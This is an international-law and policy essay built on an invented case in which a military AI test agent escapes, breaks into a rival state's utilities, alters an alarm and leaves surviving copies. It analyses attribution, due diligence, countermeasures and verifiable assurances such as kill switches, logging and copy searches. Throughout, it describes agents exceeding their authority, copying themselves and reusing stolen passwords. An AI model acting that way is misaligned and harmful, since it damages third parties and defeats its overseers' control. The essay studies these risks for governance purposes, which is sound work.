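Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Fault is not a general requirement. Some rules, such as the ban on genocide, require intent, but where a rule doesn't mention intent, only the act matters.

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ the state's own act, whatever the organ's rank, so the rule covers military units as well as ministries. Article 7 applies almost directly to the claim. Under it, an organ's conduct remains the state's act even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that it was acting in its official capacity. Other parts of the government can't change this by disowning the conduct.

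Governments arrived at this rule because they had faced the same problem with human agents. In 1898 Spain argued that without the rule there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders, and that states would take advantage of this. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks when he didn't pay, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means their rank gave them.

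By saying in its notice that the agent belonged to its armed forces, State A has also established a link between the operation and its government that State B might never have proved. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, says that tracing an operation to government machines is usually insufficient evidence that the government was behind it.

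### An agent that nobody was steering

The Commission wrote Articles 4 and 7 with officials in mind, but for nineteen hours no official in State A was directing the agent. Lawyers disagree about which conduct counts as the state's act in such a case.

On one view, the agent is an instrument, and whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* treats such systems as tools that people use, with legality generally depending on the nature and extent of their effects. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, reach a similar conclusion through Article 4. They argue that if a military cyber command fields the system, it makes no difference who or what carried out the action.

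The other view starts from the Commission's commentary, under which nothing counts as a state's act without "some action or omission by a human being or group". Read strictly, the agent's break-in would not be an act of the state. The state's conduct would consist of what people did or failed to do: writing the task, leaving the internet connection in place, and ignoring the alert. *State International Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons and Cyber Operations*, an article in a Peruvian journal, proposes looking across design, deployment and use, which gives a lawyer more human decisions and omissions to examine.

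In the invented case State A is responsible on both views, but State B has to show different things under each. If the intrusion itself is State A's act, State B has to show only that the intrusion broke a rule. If only human conduct counts, State B has to connect the harm to a wrongful decision or omission. The decision to run the test doesn't qualify, because testing on one's own network is lawful. The duty officer's seventeen hours make the connection fairly easy to show here. It would be much harder if a careful unit's sealed network had failed because of an unknown flaw.

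The instrument view seems stronger. When an Indian missile came down in Pakistan in 2022, nobody had to show that a person had decided to send it there before treating the launch as India's. Unlike a missile, an agent chooses its own steps, but so do officers, and Article 7 covers officers who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. To deny responsibility, State A would have to argue that its agent was too independent to count as a tool but still too mechanical to count as an official. Some scholars would close that gap by treating fully autonomous weapons as something close to state organs.

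State A's best remaining argument is that the agent wasn't acting in an official capacity. A state isn't responsible for a crime that an officer commits as a private person, and an agent that kept itself running on stolen computing power for some purpose of its own might look comparable. But the men who shot Caire also had private reasons, and Mexico was still held responsible. An agent that escaped with a military unit's tools and passwords would still be using means the state had given it.

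Whether anyone goes to prison is a separate question from whether the state is responsible. Malik and colleagues point to an obstacle in the law on commanders whose subordinates commit war crimes. In the Blaškić case, the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander is liable only if he had information that put him on notice, and that knowing of a low risk is not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, since it also covers commanders who should have known. An agent working at machine speed may act before its commander has any warning, so a state can be fully responsible for an act for which no court could convict anyone.

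### When a contractor runs the agent

In a second variant, State A's unit hires a company to look for weaknesses in the monitoring software, and the company's agent escapes into State B. The answer depends on what kind of work the company was doing.

Under Article 5, the conduct of a body that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority counts as the state's when the body is using that authority. The Commission's example is a security firm that guards prisons under contract. Article 7 applies to such bodies too, so their conduct still counts as the state's when they exceed their authority. A company that hacks criminal groups abroad under Washington's August memorandum could well fall into this category, but one that tests software for a fee probably doesn't.

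For ordinary contractors, State B has to rely on Article 8, which makes a state responsible for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The control test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. According to Malik and colleagues, the court found that financing, organizing and equipping the rebels, choosing targets and planning the operation as a whole were not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' conduct.

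Article 7 doesn't extend to people who fall only under Article 8. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. A lawyer would ask whether the unauthorized conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The state isn't responsible for conduct that was only loosely associated with an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". But if State A's officers had effective control of the run, State A can't avoid responsibility by showing that the agent ignored an instruction.

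Losing control of an agent barely helps a state contest attribution if its own unit ran the agent, but it may defeat attribution entirely if the state hired someone else to run it. A government worried about escapes would therefore have a legal reason to contract out its riskiest tests. State B should ask to see the contract, and ask who could monitor the run and who could stop it.

### When a company's test escapes

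The third variant is closest to what happened in 2026. A company in State A tests its own model for its own purposes, and the agent breaks into State B's electricity company. The government had no part in it, and a private person's conduct is not in itself attributable to the state. State A's claim that it authorized nothing is true, and it is enough to settle the question of attribution.

Even when the claim is true, a state can later become responsible for the agent's conduct. Under Article 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state takes on private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it did attribute the continued occupation to Iran after the country's leaders endorsed it. A ministry in State A that kept and used the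 stolen maintenance files would be taking a similar risk.

State A may also have failed in a duty of its own, which lawyers call due diligence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

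In the same judgment, the Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters. But since Britain couldn't investigate there, the Court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. That reasoning would also help a state harmed by an AI agent, because AI makes operations harder for the victim to detect, as the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* points out. The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the channel for mines without permission. Britain had defended the sweep partly as a way to secure evidence, so State B would face the same objection if it broke into the company's machines to check the claim.

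The Tallinn Manual adapts the duty to cyber operations. A state must take all feasible measures to end an operation from its territory once it knows, or should know, that the operation is affecting another state's rights with serious adverse consequences. The manual rejects a general duty to monitor networks or prevent every misuse. Under this rule, State B has a fairly narrow complaint about the company's escaped agent. A locked server and some copied files may not be serious enough, although a changed alarm at a water utility comes closer. State A's duty would begin when its government learned of the run or should have learned of it, and by then the agent might have stopped.

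This timing creates an awkward incentive, because the less a government hears from its AI companies, the later its duty begins. State B can argue that, after the summer of 2026, any government with such companies should have known that test agents escape. But that shows knowledge of a general danger, and the Manual refers to knowledge of a particular operation.

In official statements in 2020 and 2021, the United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand each doubted that there was enough state practice, or enough belief in a legal obligation, to make the duty customary law in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Estonia are among those that treat it as binding there. The sceptics have accepted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts of this kind. A group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed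 on that norm in 2015.

The United States disputes that this rule exists, so it would have trouble accusing China of breaking it if a Chinese company's agent strayed into an American utility's systems. The same position protects the United States from that accusation when the agent comes from an American company, and all the companies known to have lost control of agents in 2026 are American.

### Lost control as an excuse

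A government whose own unit ran the agent might still plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. The standard example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border. Losing control of an agent may not qualify, because under Article 23 the event must be beyond the state's control and not easily foreseeable, and the state can't rely on a situation due to its own conduct.

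The Commission excludes situations that a state's neglect caused, even when the injury was an accident. In 1906 a French warship was holding rifle practice in the Chinese harbour of Chefoo when a bullet killed an officer on a passing American ship. The United States accepted that the death was an accident but still obtained reparation, because the officers in charge should have stopped firing when the ship came into the line of fire.

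State A's best reply is that a state can plead force majeure even if it contributed to the event, provided it did so unwittingly and in good faith. That might have worked for the first company whose agent got out, if companies could plead force majeure under international law, but it is a poor argument for a unit that left an internet connection in place after reading about earlier escapes. The excuse also lasts only as long as the impossibility does, and somebody could have switched the machine off once the alert sounded at the second hour.

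State A has a better case if its agent was hijacked. If a foreign service took over the machines and locked State A's officers out, the takeover could resemble the Commission's example of a state that loses control over part of its territory because of an insurrection. State A would still have to show that it hadn't left the machines open to takeover.

### What the claim can still change

Even where the act is State A's, it may have broken no rule, and here the absence of intent sometimes matters.

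| Rule State B could invoke | What State B must show | Does it help State A that nobody intended the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Interference on its territory, usually some damage or loss of function | Generally not, but Britain denies that this is a separate rule in cyberspace |
| Non-intervention | Coercion over a matter that State B is entitled to decide for itself | Usually, since it is hard to coerce anyone by accident |
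| Use of force | Effects on the scale of a physical attack | Disputed |
| Due diligence | That State A knew, or should have known, and did not act | No, because the duty concerns knowledge |

In the invented case, State B's best argument is that the operation violated its sovereignty, but it is uncertain whether this would succeed. Many governments regard spying as lawful, or at least not unlawful in itself, so the copied files may add little to this argument. The Tallinn Manual treats an operation as a violation of sovereignty if it forces the victim to replace physical equipment, but it records no agreement on whether lesser effects, such as a forty-minute lockout, are enough.

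The dispute about intent matters most when the effects are severe. Suppose the altered alarm had let a storage tank overflow and people had drowned. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) observes that states have often pleaded mistake or misidentification, but argues that the law on force depends on objective facts. On that view, the deaths would settle whether State A had used force, even if its claim was sincere.

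The International Court's *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, however, gives some support to a state that truthfully says it aimed at nobody, at least on whether the victim may respond with force in self-defence. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s after a missile and mines struck ships in the Gulf. In finding that Iran had not carried out an armed attack on the United States, the Court considered, among other things, whether anyone had aimed the missile and the mines at American ships. The Court also allowed the United States no discretion in judging whether force was necessary, so State B would be unwise to count on an honest but mistaken belief that the intrusion was an attack to justify bombing the unit's building.

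State B may take countermeasures that do not involve force. These are acts, such as suspending a trade obligation, that would normally be unlawful but are permitted against a state that has committed a wrong. They must aim to make State A stop the wrongful act and repair the harm, and may not be used as punishment. They should be reversible as far as possible. Article 51 also requires them to be commensurate with the injury, taking account of how grave the wrongful act was.

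The claim has its greatest practical effect on which countermeasures are proportionate. An accident is presumably less grave than a planned operation with the same results, so the limit is lower. State A can lower it further. If it has shut down every copy of the agent, given State B the stolen passwords and offered to pay, State B has little left to compel it to do. The Commission thinks it highly unlikely that a state in that position could properly be the target of countermeasures merely because it had not also given the apology the victim demanded.

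State B bears the risk of getting the facts wrong. If it disrupts State A's government servers and the agent turns out to have belonged to a private company, State B may itself have committed a wrongful act. The law on countermeasures doesn't restrict unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as calling off talks. Even during countermeasures, a state must respect diplomats and follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two governments. A voluntary incident channel has no such protection, so State B could stop answering it without breaking any law.

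### Stopping, repairing and reassuring

If the act was wrongful, State A owes cessation and reparation. Article 30 requires it to stop a continuing wrong. For an agent, this duty plausibly covers the second copy and any stored password that would let another agent back in, as well as the run that State A switched off at the nineteenth hour.

Under Article 31 the state must make full reparation, wiping out the consequences of the act as far as possible. State A would delete the copied files, help restore the alarm setting and pay for the engineers' time. It owes this even if State B demands nothing, so it has a legal as well as a practical reason to tell State B what happened at the water utility, which nobody there had noticed. Governments often pay without conceding that they owe reparation, as the United States did after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because an admission would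 affect later cases.

Article 30 also requires assurances and guarantees that the wrong will not recur, but only "if circumstances so require". The Commission kept the wording loose because states had made excessive demands. In the LaGrand case of 2001, the United States had failed to tell two German brothers facing the death penalty that they could contact their consulate. Germany asked for assurances, and the International Court accepted the general programme of compliance that the United States had already described. The Court added that if the failure happened again in such a case, the United States would have to review the conviction, by means of its own choosing. State B can therefore claim a right to some assurance, but the law does little to specify which one.

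### Telling one's own legislature

State A owes all of this to State B. International law doesn't require State A to tell its own parliament anything, and the officers who could confirm or contradict the claim may never face questions from outside the government.

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed that a government be required to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive operation by an autonomous system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established which unit deployed the system and who commanded it, and that they had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the officials who made these checks in closed session. Malik and colleagues reason that a false written summary is easy to produce,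 but that several officials would struggle to keep up a false story under questioning. They know of no direct test of this theory.

They then examined six committees, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could receive such a notice today. The laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations. Britain's committee may consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing one. Australia's may not review particular operations at all, whether past, current or proposed. The exception is the pair of American intelligence committees, and only for covert action. Military cyber operations are reported to other committees in a quarterly briefing, although American law requires written notice within 48 hours of a military operation to kill or capture a particular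 person.

Canada's law comes closest to what Malik and colleagues want. A minister may keep an ongoing activity from the review committee but has to give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorization record at the start.

They admit that a government could avoid the whole arrangement by never finding that it has established who commanded the deployment, because the duty to notify, as first drafted, begins only with the government's own finding. They write that this weakness "cannot be closed from inside the notification requirement" and that the law would have to attach the duty to the authorization itself.

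That change would still not cover State A's agent. As with the American rules on covert action, there is no operation to authorize when a test spreads beyond the laboratory. If the duty also covered tests, committees would receive many notices about tests in which nothing happened. But the notice about State A's test would have recorded the task and the open internet connection before anyone had a reason to change the account.

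## What reassurance a rival can reasonably ask for

International law doesn't settle which assurances State B can ask for. In the invented case, State B's ministers meet the day after State A makes its claim outright and draw up a first list of demands. They want State A to delete the model, admit the intrusion in public, name every AI agent its armed forces use, let State B's inspectors into the unit's building, and guarantee that no copy of the agent survives.

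State A would refuse most of this whether it was lying or not, so State B would learn nothing from the refusal.

### A test for a demand

A demand is reasonable if it meets three conditions.

1. Meeting it makes the affected state safer, or is harder for a lying government than for an honest one.
2. An honest government can meet it without exposing secrets that have nothing to do with the incident.
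3. The affected state would accept the same demand if its own agent had got into the other side's networks.

Few of the ministers' ideas are reasonable requests. A list of every military agent would expose secrets unrelated to the electricity company. State B would never let State A's inspectors into its own military buildings, so it can't expect the same access. Deleting the model might make State B slightly safer, but it would destroy what a neutral expert would need for a rerun, and nobody outside State A could confirm the deletion. State B could instead ask State A to lock the model away, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

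The third condition needs some care when one state uses far more agents than the other. If State B hardly uses agents, it can accept rules that would severely limit State A's programme but barely affect its own activities. Its ministers should ask what rules they would accept if they ran as many agents as State A does.

### Words, payments and promises

"It will not happen again" is easy to say, and a government that meant to do it again would say the same. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk.

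*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a larger version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper starts from a distinction that the political scientist James Fearon drew in 1997. A government can sink costs, by spending something it won't recover whatever it does later, or tie its hands, so that it suffers later if it breaks its word. Mobilizing troops does some of both.

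Sunk costs work badly for reassurance, according to Patell and Guest, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone and will make the same sacrifice. Likewise, if State A ordered the intrusion, it wants to escape retaliation at least as much as if it didn't, so State B would learn very little from a large gift to its water utility. A demand helps State B tell the two cases apart only if it takes away something that a lying government wants and an honest one doesn't, such as continued access to the pumps.

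Tying hands is more promising, but Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a government's intentions can change when its ministers do. The most serious problem they raise, that a state may grow too powerful to care about its reputation, hardly applies here because State A will still need to trade with State B next year.

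The wording of a promise also matters. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The agreement was short-lived. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, explains that neither side trusts the other to judge intent, and he thinks the failure bears on AI as well. State B should therefore ask for promises about conduct that somebody could observe. "We will not run such an agent on a machine with an internet connection" is better than "we will not deliberately enter your networks", which State A could claim to have kept all along.

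### The first hours

State B can ask for four things before anyone knows why the agent strayed.

| Demand | Cost to an honest state | Cost to a lying state | How compliance shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | A lost test | The operation and the access it had won | Commands in State B's networks end at the stated minute | A second copy carries on |
| Confirm the stop and give the time | Embarrassment if the officer is wrong | A statement that State B's logs could disprove | State B's last trace comes before that time | State A confirms before looking for copies |
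| Give technical indicators | Some knowledge of how its agents work | The same, plus any hidden footholds they reveal | Defenders find traces where State A told them to look | The list contains only what State B already knew |
| Keep the line open | A qualified official on duty at night | A story to keep straight over many calls | Someone who can reach the unit answers | Nobody picks up |

Technical indicators are the addresses, accounts, file fingerprints and stolen passwords that let defenders recognize an intruder. They are the hardest of these demands for an honest state to meet, because State A's intelligence service may be using the same tools for unrelated, ordinary spying elsewhere in State B. If State A hands over a way to recognize the tools, State B will find those operations too. So State B can reasonably ask for the accounts, passwords, addresses and leftover files from these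 particular runs of the agent, but not for a way to recognize the tools. It can work out a good deal about the tools from its own machines anyway.

Governments have failed to keep a line open, though it sounds like the easiest demand to meet. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on the military line. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese side did not connect the call, although Beijing was the one claiming an accident, having said that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course.

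Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with designated AI emergency contact points between the relevant agencies and making them more formal over time. Contact points are a smaller thing to ask for than a hotline between leaders, and a government would lose less face by using them.

### Showing that an agent has stopped

State A can prove that it stopped one run by telling State B the minute it cut the run off. State B then checks that the commands on its own machines ended by that time. The stop at 23:00 on Monday would pass this check for the first copy.

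The state can't prove that nothing else is running. An agent consists of a model, a program that lets the model use tools, and whatever notes and passwords it has collected. These are all files, and copying them doesn't change the originals. The largest models need costly machines to run, but a list of passwords can be stored anywhere, and a different agent can pick it up, as happened inside OpenAI. Even an operator that searches its own systems in earnest can miss a copy for days, as OpenAI did.

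Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that trained experts can independently confirm such physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent. Patell and Guest add that a rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no others. To confirm the second, it might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the other country.

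The guarantee that State B's ministers wanted is therefore one that no honest government could truthfully sign. A liar would sign it at once.

State B can still get a weaker but useful assurance. State A can list the copies it found, the machines and storage it searched, and the ones it hasn't reached. State B can make a surviving copy less useful by cancelling the stolen passwords and fixing the flaws the agent used. Its engineers can also cancel the contractor's password on every real machine but leave it working on a decoy with no access to real systems. If the password is used after Monday night, someone or something still has it.

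Weeks without any sign of the agent are also evidence that no copy survives, though weaker evidence than people expect. Suppose State B's staff think there is a 20 percent chance that a copy survives, and that an active copy would be detected in any one week with a probability of 30 percent. An active copy would go undetected for eight weeks only about 6 percent of the time, so if any surviving copy must be active, eight quiet weeks lower the staff's estimate to between 1 and 2 percent. But a copy might also sit on a backup disk until somebody starts it. If the staff think a surviving copy is as likely to be idle as active, the same eight weeks lower the estimate only to about 12 percent. Waiting reveals almost nothing about idle copies, so State B should press State A hardest on its search of storage.

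### The first days

| Demand | Cost to an honest state | Cost to a lying state | How compliance shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Storage, and a custodian outside the unit | Evidence against itself, or a gap to explain | A code computed from the records on the first day still matches later | Someone edited the records before computing the code |
| List the other affected systems | Embarrassment before each victim | Access to places where nobody had noticed it | Owners find traces where State A pointed | The search is incomplete and another victim turns up |
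| Name a contact | One official with authority to speak | One person whose answers State B can compare over weeks | The same person answers, with facts from the unit | The contact has a title and no access |

Even a state that never sealed its logs in advance can send State B, on the first day, a single code computed from all the records it holds. State B can later use the code to check whether those records have been edited since, but not whether somebody changed them earlier, such as on Monday night.

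State B should ask only for a list of affected systems in its own territory. If State A's agent also got into a company in a third country, State A is responsible for telling that country. State B can ask State A whether it has done so, and it can ask the third country what it found.

These deadlines assume that the government can get the facts, but it may not be able to when a company ran the agent. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has broad authority over the companies, but several ministries and agencies share supervision of them, and it has no specialized central body for AI safety. Neither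 government now receives the information that an incident channel would need to carry.

Washington or Beijing might thus miss a three-day deadline in good faith. If the agent belongs to a company, State B could more reasonably ask what State A's government has ordered the company to do, and when. On the first day, before it understands the incident, a government can order the company to preserve all records.

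### The first weeks

| Demand | Cost to an honest state | Cost to a lying state | How compliance shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Embarrassment about its own carelessness | A detailed story that officers, allies or leaks could contradict | The findings fit State B's traces, including those it kept to itself | The report covers the agent and leaves out the people |
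| Access for a neutral party | The readers may remember secrets | The readers may notice missing records or a nervous officer | The neutral party lists what it read and what State A withheld | State A chooses everything the party sees |
| Repair and payment | Money | The same money | State B receives it, and the damage is gone | State A treats the payment as the end of the questions |

Payment only partly meets the test. Paying for engineers' time and a corrected alarm makes State B safer. A larger payment doesn't, and it costs a government the same whether its explanation is true or false, so State B shouldn't treat it as evidence that the explanation is true. State B may still have a legal right to the money, and payment seems to have helped after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

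A refundable deposit would be better evidence. Patell and Guest discuss an arrangement in which a third party holds a state's assets and returns them only if the state keeps its word. Suppose State A deposits assets worth 5 units and loses them if another of its agents enters State B's networks within two years. An honest government that has fixed the problem might put the chance of that at 5 percent, for an expected loss of 0.25. A government that plans to repeat the trick, and thinks State B has a 50 percent chance of tracing it, would expect to lose 2.5. An outright payment of 5 would cost either government the full 5.

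The deposit has to be forfeited after any second escape, intended or not, or the two sides will argue about motives again. It also shouldn't go to State B, which would then profit from finding a second escape. Patell and Guest mention another weakness, that an aggressor could wait until it had its assets back. They consider such schemes far outside normal security policy, and no government appears to have tried one after an accident. The sums would at least be small in a dispute about two utilities.

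As part of the repair, State B can also ask State A to report the flaw that let the agent in to the software's manufacturer. Reporting it protects every company that uses the software and removes a way back in for a government that was planning to return. An honest State A may also resent the request if its unit was collecting flaws for a future war, so the request doesn't perfectly distinguish honest states from dishonest ones. Real governments might accept it. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks, and one of those was using new models to close flaws in open source software. The sample is small and consists of people Kimmel knew professionally, but they were the more pessimistic of his two groups.

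### Rules for the next agent

| Demand | Cost to an honest state | Cost to a lying state | How compliance shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Slower tests | A signature on the next operation | Barely; State B sees the text of the rule | Officers sign in bulk, or one unit gets an exemption |
| Logging | Storage and discipline | A record of the next order | Sealed codes arrive on schedule | The agent runs on a machine outside the log |
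| Limits on targets | Options in a future war | The same options, plus any operations under way | Breaches show on the victim's machines | The two sides read the categories differently |
| Joint review | Officials' time | Repeated questions about the same night | The meeting takes place and changes a procedure | An unrelated quarrel cancels it |

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is that a human must be involved in major military actions. State A's test also involved a human, who typed the task and started the run, so State B needs a more specific rule about who may start an agent that can break into networks, on what machine, and with whose signature. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a related argument in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions humans must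 make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Nuclear weapons offer a model for enforcing such a rule, since some have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without an authorization code. As Patell and Guest note, the locks constrain an individual but leave the military as a whole free to fire. A similar lock on State A's test machines would stop a colonel who wanted to launch an intrusion on his own, but not a minister who wanted one.

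State B also has to consider what State A would have done without being asked. A government has its own reasons to keep its agents from escaping, so better containment and logging show little about its motives. But they still reduce the danger, which is enough to pass the test. Just Security recommended several of the same measures for companies that hack for the US government, including real-time monitoring and a built-in way to shut the agent down. An American negotiator who asked China for these measures could point out that Americans had proposed them for their own side.

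Proposals from both countries include limits on targets. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written before the official talks of 2024, proposed discussing AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment, electrical grids and air traffic control. If State A and State B had agreed on such a list, the agent's entry into the water utility would have violated it, regardless of anyone's intent. But both sides would have to define the categories the same way, and Kimmel warns that Chinese and American officials can use the same safety vocabulary for different purposes.

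It is much safer to build such a limit into an agent by blocking everything except the test network, since the agent has no need to go anywhere else for a test. State B would not have to reveal anything. Blocking the addresses of every protected system instead would require State B to give State A a list of its power stations, dams and hospitals with their network addresses, which would be useful to any attacker.

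The joint review could take place in the standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose. They argue that talks between Washington and Beijing last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical use out of them. But China suspended law enforcement and climate talks as well as military ones after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. State B should get its most important answers in writing before the review, so that it still has them if the talks are suspended over something unrelated, such as tariffs.

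### When demands buy silence

With the invented numbers used earlier, an honest State A makes the claim as long as admitting an accident harms it by less than 7.8, on a scale where retaliation harms it by 10. That calculation assumed State B had already caught the intruder. But nobody in State B had noticed the agent in the water utility, so State A could also have said nothing.

Let q be the chance that State B would find that intrusion and trace it to State A. Keeping quiet then costs State A 10q on average. Speaking costs R, the price of admitting the accident and meeting the demands that follow. It also carries a 10 percent risk that State B wrongly takes the explanation for a lie, which would cost 22 (the retaliation plus a penalty of 12 for lying), or 2.2 on average. So an honest State A speaks up when

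R < 10q − 2.2.

For a lying State A, the chance of exposure is 30 percent and the last figure becomes 6.6.

| Chance that State B would find out | Highest R at which an honest State A speaks | Highest R at which a lying State A speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.8 | It stays silent at any price |
| 25% | 0.3 | It stays silent at any price |

State B can reasonably ask for a lot when it caught the intruder itself. When State A volunteers an incident that State B would probably have missed, even moderate demands will discourage the next honest government from coming forward. Light demands attract few liars, because a lying government would do better to say nothing. State B should therefore ask for less about the water utility, which State A disclosed, than about the electricity company, where State B detected the agent itself, even though the agent's presence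 at the water utility was more dangerous.

State B can also discourage silence by adding a penalty for hiding an intrusion that it later discovers. With a penalty of 5, State A's expected loss from silence is 15q, and at even odds of discovery an honest State A will accept demands worth up to 5.3 instead of 2.8. This works only if State B is gentler with governments that come forward and those governments know it beforehand.

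State A's ministers decide at hour 6, before State B has asked for anything, so they have to guess R. An official who expects the worst will advise silence. Companies reporting to a regulator can sometimes stay anonymous, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats anonymity as one of seven features that a designer has to settle. A state can't report its agent anonymously to the state the agent entered, but it can know in advance what will follow a report if the two governments have agreed on the list of demands before a crisis.

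### What the affected state owes in return

State B should hold back retaliation for a stated period and say what would extend it, because an open-ended pause would give State A unlimited time to hide evidence if it is lying. Three days would cover the first notice and the update. Thirty more would cover the findings, provided that State A delivers on schedule. State B can keep shutting out the agent, cancelling passwords and warning other utilities without anyone's permission, because these measures are defensive.

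Holding back also protects State B from failures in its own AI systems. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* observes that retaliating with AI-enabled military systems creates another opportunity for one to fail or to provoke an escalatory spiral. If State B's agent also acted without authorization, each government would be asking the other to believe that its agent's action was unintended. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five showed some escalation, occasionally sudden and hard to predict. Those models are old now, but Fujimoto and Benz cite a later study of twelve newer ones with similar results.

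State B shouldn't exploit what State A tells it, either. It should use the indicators only to find this agent and the transcripts only to check this claim. But State B can't forget a software flaw once its experts have read about it, and in some countries the agency that defends networks also breaks into them. State B could make the same promise while planning to break it, so by the standard it applies to State A, the promise should count for little. State A will notice a broken promise only if its other operations start to fail soon after it hands over the data, or if someone uses the flaws it disclosed against it. It should choose what to disclose assuming that State B will use some of it.

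Some duties are easy for State B to meet. It can tell State A at once if the decoy password is used, and it can give State A the times it needs to search its own records. If it has accused State A in public and later accepts the explanation, it should say so just as publicly. And once State A has met a demand, State B shouldn't replace it with a bigger one, or the next government will see no point in meeting any.

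### State B's reply and State A's answer

On the second Thursday, ten days after State A cut off its agent, State B replies to the claim. It says it will hold off retaliating for thirty days, or longer if State A keeps to the dates, and will use what State A sends only for defence and for checking the explanation. It asks for seven things, and State A answers the following Monday.

| State B asks for | Within | State A's answer |
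|---|---|---|
| The number of copies found, and a list of what State A has searched | 3 days | Four copies, all stopped. It has searched every machine in the unit but not all the backups, and it can't rule out other copies. |
| A finished search of all runs with the same set-up | 7 days | Done: 240 runs, and no victims beyond the two utilities |
| The internet setting of each of those runs | 7 days | Supplied: 236 of the 240 had a connection |
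| A report of the flaw to the software's manufacturer | 7 days | Done |
| Two experts from a neutral country to read the transcripts and question the duty officer and his commander | 30 days | Yes to the transcripts and the duty officer. The commander will give a written statement only. |
| Payment for the engineers' time and the tank alarm | 60 days | Agreed, without admitting liability |
| A rule that no such agent runs on a connected machine | 90 days | Agreed; the text will follow |

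This is a fairly good answer. State A admits that it can't rule out other copies, as an honest government would have to. The settings show that the run was not an exception, but a unit with a deliberately permissive mandate would have left the same connections in place. The commander is therefore the most useful witness, but State A has held him back.

State B's more suspicious staff had put the odds at 3 to 1 that this was an accident. They think a government with something to hide would be twice as likely as an honest one to protect the commander, so the odds fall to 3 to 2, or 60 percent. If the ministers think punishing an honest State A would be as bad as letting a lying one off, they should accept the explanation as long as an accident is more likely than not. A second disappointment of the same size, such as neutral experts finding half the transcripts missing, would bring the odds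 to 3 to 4, and State B should then stop accepting the explanation. If the ministers think punishing an honest government would be twice as bad as letting a lying one off, they can keep accepting it until a third disappointment.

State B should withdraw its acceptance immediately if it discovers, for example, that a diplomat from State A has quoted something found only in the copied maintenance files, that an instruction in a transcript or from an officer names the electricity company, or that someone has entered State B's networks again using a password that State A's records show it knew about and never disclosed. If someone uses the decoy password once, State B should instead report it and ask for another search, because State A had warned that a copy might survive.

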